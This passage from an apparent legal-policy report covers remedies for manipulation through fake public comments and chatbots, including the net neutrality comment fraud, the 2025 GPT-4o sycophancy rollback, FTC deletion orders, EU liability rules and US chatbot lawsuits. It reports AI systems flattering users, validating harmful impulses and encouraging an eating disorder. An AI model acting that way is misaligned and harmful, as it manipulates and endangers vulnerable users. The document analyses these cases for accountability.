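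But speed increases the risk of error. When Clark and Lewandowsky wrongly flagged the real confession as a deepfake, belief in the official's guilt fell by 0.9 points, so a hasty, mistaken notice could protect a politician who really had been buying votes. On the Friday, Facebook could have truthfully told listeners that both people in the recording denied it was real and that fact-checkers had found signs of AI, and left the firmer statement until someone had finished the analysis.

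## Public decisions made after floods of fake comments

An agency that finds fake comments in its files can easily delete them, but it may already have made its decision. It can't recalculate that decision with a formula, the way a shopping site can recalculate an average rating after deleting fake reviews.

### How much a comment counts

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US federal agency must normally publish a proposed rule, invite written comments and consider them. It must then explain its decision and respond to the significant points. If it ignores a serious objection, it may lose in court. It doesn't have to follow the majority, so one engineer's letter about a technical flaw may matter more than a million form letters.

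California imposes similar duties. State agencies must accept comments on proposed regulations, and local bodies must let people speak at regular meetings, according to *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI and public participation.

Sending 20,000 copies of the same objection gives it little more legal weight than sending one. But the copies can have a great deal of political influence, because many decision-makers are elected and treat a full inbox as a sign of what voters want.

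### The net neutrality repeal of 2017

Net neutrality is the principle that broadband providers should treat all online content equally, without blocking it, slowing it down or charging extra for it. In December 2017, after receiving more than 22 million comments, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, voted three to two to repeal its net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

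Nearly half of the fake comments came from an industry campaign to repeal net neutrality rules. Broadband for America, a trade group, spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million of them, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. These comments used real people's names and details without their consent, Law&Crime reported. A 19-year-old student sent another 7.7 million fake comments, which supported net neutrality and used invented names, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*

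Neither operation needed generative AI. The student used ordinary software, and the trade group used marketing firms that were supposed to recruit real supporters but mostly fabricated people's consent.

The FCC knew about the suspicious comments before it voted to repeal net neutrality rules, and refused to wait for an investigation. In its order, it argued that the law did not require it to verify commenters' identities, and that the fake comments had not prevented it from finding and answering the points that mattered. A federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal in *Mozilla v. FCC* in 2019, for reasons unrelated to the fake comments.

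The fake comments mattered more in a separate case, in which The New York Times sued the FCC for server records that could help trace them. In 2020, Judge Lorna Schofield ordered the agency to release the records, reasoning that public consultation has failed if fraudulent comments drown out genuine ones. Her ruling could not reopen the net neutrality repeal.

Only the suppliers of the fake comments paid penalties. Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media agreed to $4.4 million in penalties and disgorgement, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. Another three firms paid $615,000 in 2023. James found that the broadband companies had ignored warning signs, but she had no evidence that they knew directly of the fraud. The penalties slightly exceeded the cost of the fake comments, and the repeal that the broadband companies had wanted stayed in place.

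A later FCC restored the rules in 2024, but another appeals court struck them down in January 2025, holding that the agency lacked the legal power to impose them. The fake comments played no part in either decision.

### Southern California's vote on gas appliances

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on two rules meant to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. Households could still have bought gas appliances, but manufacturers would have paid $50 to $500 for each one they sold. The staff estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives between 2027 and 2053.

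On 6 June 2025, the district's board rejected the rules 7–5, then voted 7–4 to send them back to a committee. The board had received more than 30,000 written comments, according to CalMatters (2025). In February 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that more than 20,000 objections had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reprints the story under a headline that goes beyond the evidence, since the reporter could not establish how the campaign had used AI.

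Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. He has not disclosed who paid for the campaign.

In *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored interview in Campaigns and Elections, Klink said the aim was "real emails from real voters". CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the firm had contacted more than half a million people from its database and helped them send personal messages instead of form letters. When the district amended the rules midway, the campaign started again and produced three times as many emails. Klink believed that CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference", and Clevinger said they had won by one vote. But one changed vote would have produced a 6–6 tie, which would normally defeat a proposal, so the rules needed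 two changed votes to pass.

Both men were advertising their services, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Once journalists began asking about the emails, Klink described them more modestly, as part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules.

### What the checks showed

The district's staff contacted 172 people whose names appeared on the comments. According to Takemura in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it.

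The district rightly called this inconclusive. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised messages could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. To estimate it to within five percentage points, the staff would need about 377 replies, which would mean contacting about 13,000 people at the same response rate. Telephone calls might get more replies than emails, which many recipients would reasonably mistake for a scam.

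Staff also found that many messages came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. This proves little by itself, because a platform may send messages on behalf of people who have agreed to them. It is harder to explain another email, which thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own agency had written.

The use of AI is also unproven. CiviClick offers AI tools for personalising messages, but Clevinger denied using them in this campaign. A Sierra Club campaigner told Takemura that he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. The evidence so far shows that the campaign was paid and that at least three people disown messages sent in their names. Nobody has established who wrote about 20,000 messages.

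Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. State lawmakers and local politicians joined the call in March 2026, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). ("Astroturf" means a paid campaign that imitates a grassroots one.) Neither office had opened a formal investigation by mid-March, and no later findings are known.

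The board is not known to have voted again by early December 2026. South Coast AQMD's page on the proposals, *Proposed Amended Rules (PAR) 1111 and 1121*, lists the old rules as still in effect.

### When officials deny that comments swayed them

The outcome test that courts use for elections looks easier to apply here than after a national vote, because the ballots were public and the question is whether two of seven named people would have voted differently without the emails.

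Their motives are still hard to establish. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision, and that the agency usually gets a handful of comments on an item. But CalMatters attributed the vote mostly to worries about affordability. The day before the vote, the top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles had threatened to sue if the rules passed, and some members gave that as one reason for voting no, according to LAist. The Orange County Board of Supervisors' press release *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025) credited more than 250 people who had spoken out against the rules. About 250 people took part in the meeting, but some spoke in favour.

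Asking the seven members whether the fake comments swayed them would not settle the question. Officials have reason to deny being swayed, either because admitting it would mean admitting they were fooled or because they like the result. American courts rarely let challengers question officials about their private reasoning, so judges mostly judge a decision by its written explanation, which the agency's lawyers help write.

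The organisers of the net neutrality campaign wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, according to James's report, as quoted by Fierce Network. Pai already favoured repeal. The comments were meant to make his decision easier to defend, so they could have succeeded without changing any commissioner's mind.

### Is a corrupted consultation wrong in itself?

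Fake comments do some harm whatever the agency decides. A forged letter misrepresents the named person's opinion to her government, whether or not anyone reads it, and people who wrote honestly are less likely to be noticed. On this view, which Schofield's reasoning supports, the agency has failed to give the public the fair hearing it owes them, even if it would have made the same decision anyway. Like North Carolina's taint rule, this approach also denies manipulators any benefit from hiding their methods.

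But cancelling every decision that follows a flood of fake comments would give anyone with a simple program a veto. The student who sent 7.7 million comments opposed the repeal, and under such a rule could have defeated it by fraud. Limiting the rule to fakes that favoured the winning side would not help much, because opponents could forge those too.

A more workable rule would treat large-scale impersonation as a reason to decide again, without presuming that the first decision was wrong. The agency would check a proper sample of the comments, publish the results, set aside the comments it could not trust and vote on whether to keep its decision. It would still have to consider any sound argument in the discarded comments, because a comment from a fake resident can still identify a real problem, such as one with the electricity grid.

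### Sending back, reopening, voting again or fining

A court can send a rule back to the agency, but only if someone sues in time. Challengers normally have 60 days to contest an FCC order, and James published her findings more than three years after the repeal. Even if a court sends a matter back, the agency may reach the same decision. In *Mozilla*, the judges left the repeal in force but returned three questions to the FCC, including the effect on public safety. The agency considered them in 2020 and kept the repeal. The remedy is even less useful when an agency refuses to regulate, as in Southern California, because there is no new rule for a court to cancel.

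An agency can reopen the comment period without waiting for a court. The San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator took new comments after the press exposed a similar campaign, although it did not present this as a remedy for the fakes. The campaign opposed a rule, adopted in 2023, that requires homeowners replacing a gas water heater to choose a model that emits no nitrogen oxides. According to Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, at least 85 letters against the rule came from a software company that uses AI and was paid by a business group, the Bay Area Council. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 during the campaign, though what the money paid for is unknown.

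The regulator published draft changes in July 2026 and took comments into the autumn. On 4 November, its board voted 16–1 to keep the rule but delay it until January 2028, with exemptions for poorer owners and difficult properties, according to the Bay Area Air District's *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments* (2026). CalMatters' *New deadline for phaseout of gas water heaters gives Bay Area homeowners* (2026) reports that up to half of the owners who replace a heater could avoid the switch. The opponents therefore got much of what they wanted, but the board could discount the suspect letters and had other evidence about costs.

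Reopening a consultation takes months, which helps a campaign whose aim is delay. The delay harms people who breathe the polluted air. The Southern California estimate of 2,500 lives averages more than 90 a year, though the number would be lower in the early years.

A fresh vote is quicker, and for Southern California it looks like the best choice. The rules are already with a committee, the board doesn't need a court's permission, and no manufacturer has paid a fee that the board would have to refund. Members who objected to the cost or feared a federal lawsuit could vote no again. The board should first check more of the emails. Otherwise, members would vote with the same doubts about what residents think.

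Fines alone make sense when the decision would clearly have been the same without the fake comments. They deter future campaigns only if the clients who commissioned the comments are fined as well as the companies that supplied them, which did not happen after the net neutrality repeal.

California's newest law on the subject also focuses on the people who send fake comments. SB 1159, signed on 30 September 2026, forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a person contacted a government agency. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) still lets people use AI to write their own comments, within ordinary limits on volume. The section containing the ban sets no penalty and provides no way to reopen a decision. The ban also applies only if the sender used AI, so the marketing firms that forged millions of comments in 2017 would not have broken it, and neither would CiviClick if Clevinger's denial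 is true.

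## What can be required of the AI developer

California's ban applies to people who use AI to forge comments, not to the company that built the AI. But the developer is often easier to find than the forger and better able to pay. It can alter or withdraw the model, and it usually has records of what the model wrote. If a chatbot misled someone and no forger was involved, the developer may be the only party worth pursuing.

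### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it made the model too quick to flatter users and agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had not intended this. It trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, reduced the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

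OpenAI's automated tests looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' complaints and internal monitoring had made clear that the model was too flattering. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This reduced the flattery quickly but not completely. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old model back first, according to a post by chief executive Sam Altman reported in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash,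 explains what went wrong* (2025).

As a software change, this rollback was nearly ideal. OpenAI had kept the old model and ran it on its own computers, so it did not need to persuade strangers to install anything, as Ethereum's developers did. But ChatGPT had about 500 million users, and some of them had already taken its advice. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement. ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." If someone with a real eating disorder had read that on Saturday and stopped eating, bringing back the old model on Tuesday would not have undone the harm to her health. The flattering replies also stayed in users' chat histories, so anyone who continued an old conversation fed them back to the restored model.

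OpenAI explained the problem in public posts, but is not known to have contacted users individually. A rollback can fix only the problems introduced by the latest update, and the older version may not have been safe either. Allan Brooks, a Canadian, says that ChatGPT convinced him in May 2025, after the rollback, that he had made a major mathematical discovery. His complaint, filed by the legal non-profit Tech Justice Law (2025), names GPT-4o itself as the defective product.

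### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has made companies destroy their models. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, because it takes away a product of wrongdoing much as ordinary disgorgement takes away money.

| Company and year | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Deceiving Facebook users to obtain data for predicting their personalities | The data and any algorithms derived from them |
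| Everalbum, 2021 | Misleading customers about facial recognition in its photo app | Models trained on the customers' photos |
| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Collecting young children's data without parental consent | The data and any algorithms built with them |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Facial recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | The images and any algorithms built with them |

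The FTC acted against Cambridge Analytica over how the company obtained its data, not over how it tried to influence voters, though the case looks closest to election manipulation because the company sold political targeting. The order covered algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data, as quoted in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. The company was already bankrupt, and deleting its algorithms could not have changed any vote.

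The usual argument for requiring a company to delete a model is that the company should not keep the benefit of data it had no right to use. That argument does not apply to a model that was trained lawfully but later manipulated people. Destroying all of GPT-4o over one bad update would have gone much further than necessary, because OpenAI could remove just the update.

Rite Aid is the better precedent for deleting a model over harm to people, since the FTC's main complaint was about false accusations against customers. But Rite Aid's system had one purpose, while people use a general chatbot for thousands. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that it brought the model back for paying customers within days. Some may have missed the flattery, but others had built their work around the model. Captain Compliance's *When Algorithms Harm* summarises a similar objection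 from Christina Lee, a law professor, that deletion can burden businesses that did nothing wrong while those who chose the harmful use escape.

Deleting a model makes the most sense when its purpose is manipulation. If a company trained a model to find the sales pitch most likely to make a confused pensioner hand over her savings, deleting it would affect few legitimate users.

*Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is technically hard to confirm that a company has destroyed every copy of a model, and that regulators often lack the staff to check. If the company has published the model for download, nobody can recall the copies. Deletion may also destroy evidence that victims need. The paper suggests considering whether researchers should examine the relevant data before deletion. A court could also keep a sealed copy of the model to preserve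 evidence.

### What the EU's AI Act gives the person harmed

A person who believes a company has broken the AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation can complain to a national regulator, which may investigate and stop the practice. The Act doesn't give that person a right to damages, so any claim for them must be based on national law. Some countries let people sue over the breach of a rule meant to protect them. Consumer organisations can also bring collective actions over breaches of the Act.

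She may also struggle to show that the ban applies to a case like GPT-4o's, because the ban refers to "purposefully manipulative" techniques and OpenAI did not intend to make the model flatter users. The European Commission accepts in its guidelines that a model can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, including by exploiting human feedback. That helps her, but she would still have to show that the ban's other conditions are met, including actual or likely significant harm.

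### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive requires companies to compensate people injured by defective products. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

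The directive covers only certain kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- loss or corruption of data that the person did not use professionally

A company liable for one of these harms must also pay for the resulting financial losses, such as lost wages. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a man who says that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay medical care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. A European with the same complaint about a new chatbot could claim for the injury and the income lost while recovering. If the chatbot had instead persuaded him to make a ruinous investment, he could claim nothing under the directive, because his loss would be purely financial. Lawmakers left such losses to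 national law, partly because one mistake can cause them to an almost unlimited number of people.

A lost election is even further outside the directive, because a seat in parliament is not property and losing it is not an injury. A defeated candidate who developed diagnosed depression might be able to claim for the illness, but not for losing the seat. Only individuals can claim, so a political party or the sailing club could not.

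### When a court may presume the link

An ordinary user cannot inspect a model to find out why it gave dangerous advice. The directive therefore lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The AI Act's manipulation ban might count as such a rule, but courts have not yet decided.

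If a claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose a chatbot encourages a patient to stop taking blood thinners, and he has a stroke. The logs record the advice, and a stroke is a typical result of stopping the drug. The developer might still prove that the patient had stopped taking it a week before he asked the chatbot. The presumptions work well when the difficulty is the complexity of the system, but in many manipulation cases the harder problem is determining whether the person would have made the same choice without the chatbot.

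Developers may also argue that advice is information, not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The revised directive also excludes information as such. A claimant would answer that a chatbot is software that composes its own replies, and that its design made the bad advice likely. This is the stronger argument, since the directive would otherwise do little about chatbots, but no court has ruled on it.

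In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people sue over harm caused by carelessness, including any financial loss that national law recognised. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because no agreement was in sight. The directive would have given manipulated people only limited help. It would have let a court presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output, but the claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm.

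### The chatbot suits in the United States

Most American suits over manipulative chatbots concern deaths, injuries and delusions rather than votes or trades. In the case that became the model for later suits, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself in February 2024 after using the app for months. She alleged, among other things, that the product was defective and that the company was negligent.

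The company replied that its chatbot was a service whose words were protected as free speech, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain that she treated the app as a product insofar as the alleged harm came from its design. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that its output was speech. She also kept the app's two founders in the case, along with Google, which Garcia accused of helping the company.

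Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, on undisclosed terms. The families avoided the risk of a trial, but no jury considered the evidence and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. Other judges may follow the ruling but do not have to.

*Raine v. OpenAI* may further clarify what can be required of an AI developer. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They argue that the way OpenAI designed and trained ChatGPT made such a death foreseeable. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according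 to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

Both points concern causation, and neither settles it. A product can worsen an existing danger, and one harmful answer can do damage even if many others were good. But a jury that finds ChatGPT's design defective may still rule against his parents if it cannot tell what he would have done without ChatGPT.

California's courts have grouped *Raine* with similar cases before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. There were 12 cases in February 2026 and 33 by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the families could still claim negligence but could not use the stricter rules for products. No verdict is known in any of these cases. A related federal case is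 proceeding separately because a judge refused in April to pause it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

State governments can also sue the developer. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety. They also cite its models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that it manipulated users to keep them engaged. Consumer protection laws often let a state seek penalties and changes to a product without proving what each user lost. This makes causation less of a problem, but the penalties may never reach the users.

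Chapman and colleagues reviewed nearly 100 earlier remedies and concluded that payments alone rarely change how a company behaves, because a rich company can absorb them. They recommend combining damages with orders that ban harmful design features, set safer defaults and appoint an independent monitor. Four of the eight authors work for Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the plaintiffs, so they are not neutral. But their point applies strongly to flattery, since flattery that harms some users may keep millions of others subscribing.

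### When a user is the manipulator

A developer is harder to hold responsible when someone uses its model to deceive a third person. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The developer of a voice-cloning tool would probably make a similar argument about a forged speech. The argument is reasonable for a single, ordinary-looking request, but much weaker if the company ignored repeated warnings about the same customer.

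A court can still order the developer to stop helping. In April 2026, a woman said that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to harass her, and a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked for more than three weeks while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the order came at an emergency hearing, within a week of her suit. Such an order could stop a forger from making a second fake before an election, with little effect on anyone else. It would not undo the first fake, and the forger could switch to another company's model.

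### Keeping the conversations

Many claims depend on what a chatbot wrote, which version of the model wrote it and what instructions it had. Estimating a persuasion campaign's effect requires the same information. One proposal would require developers to keep conversation logs for a fixed period and release them to the user or to a court. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but most general chatbots are not in that category, and the required logs need not contain whole conversations.

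The main objection to requiring developers to keep chats is privacy, because people tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI and many users objected, and the duty to keep new chats ended that September. Privacy disputes also arise without such orders. Two users have sued OpenAI, alleging that outside contractors read millions of private chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

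A narrower duty would avoid most of this. Developers could be required to keep every released model and system prompt, with dates, for several years. These contain no user conversations, though they contain trade secrets that a court would have to protect. Developers could still delete ordinary chats on schedule unless the user or a court asked them not to. A claimant who had saved her chat could then test the same model. This would not help if the victim had deleted the chat, or if the chat belonged to a forger, who would have every reason to delete it.

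### Telling the people affected

A developer that withdraws a manipulative model could also be required to notify the people who used it, as carmakers do when they recall a car. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have messaged everyone who had used the model that weekend, asking them to reconsider any advice it had given about their health, money or relationships. Corrections remove only part of a false belief, but someone planning to resign from a job on the model's advice might have thought again.

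It is hard to decide whom to warn. A car company knows that every car with the faulty brake is dangerous, but most people who used the flattering model probably just got a recipe or some computer code. A warning to all 500 million users would have been so vague that most would have ignored it. A more precise warning would have required OpenAI to search private conversations for signs of harm. An automated search limited to a few dangerous subjects, with no employee reading the results, seems a fair compromise, but it would miss people harmed in conversations about other subjects.

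### Compulsory insurance

A right to damages is worth little if the developer has gone bankrupt. In 2020, the European Parliament recommended that operators of high-risk AI systems be required to carry liability insurance, as drivers are. Insurers would have to pay when the company could not, and might charge careless companies more. The European Commission left this requirement out of its 2022 proposal on AI liability.

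AI manipulation is harder to insure against than car accidents. Insurers have decades of accident records but few records of AI manipulation, and a single faulty update can reach every user on the same day, whereas most crashes are unrelated. In late 2025, several insurers asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from business policies. If the law required developers to carry cover that few insurers would sell, large companies could probably insure themselves while small competitors closed. Liability insurance also pays only when someone is liable, so it would not help a person who cannot prove that the chatbot caused her loss.

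### A fund paid for by developers

A compensation fund could pay without a finding of fault. The United States has run one for vaccine injuries since 1988, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. A published table lists injuries and a time limit for each. If a listed injury appears within its time limit after vaccination, the programme presumes the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause.

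An annual levy on AI developers of ten cents per user would raise $50 million from a company with 500 million users, enough for 1,000 awards of $50,000. Claimants would not have to argue about whether a chatbot is a product, or wait years for a trial.

A compensation fund paid for by AI developers would need a rule for deciding who qualifies, and nobody has a table for persuasion like the one used to decide which injuries to presume a vaccine caused. Doctors can often link a reaction to an injection given the day before. It is harder to tell whether a chatbot caused a man to leave his wife, because he may have been unhappy for years. If the fund accepted his word, it would attract false claims and soon run out of money, but if it demanded proof, it would have to judge causation case by case, as a court does. A flat levy would also make careful developers pay for harm caused by careless ones.

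A fund would work best for harms that are easy to verify, such as a hospital admission soon after a logged conversation that recommended a dangerous dose. It could also pay the public cost of repeating an election that a court had annulled over AI-generated fakes, because the court would already have decided the difficult question of whether the fakes justified a new election, and the cost would be known. Developers would object, with some justification, to paying for a forger's crime, but otherwise taxpayers would pay, and they had even less chance of preventing it.
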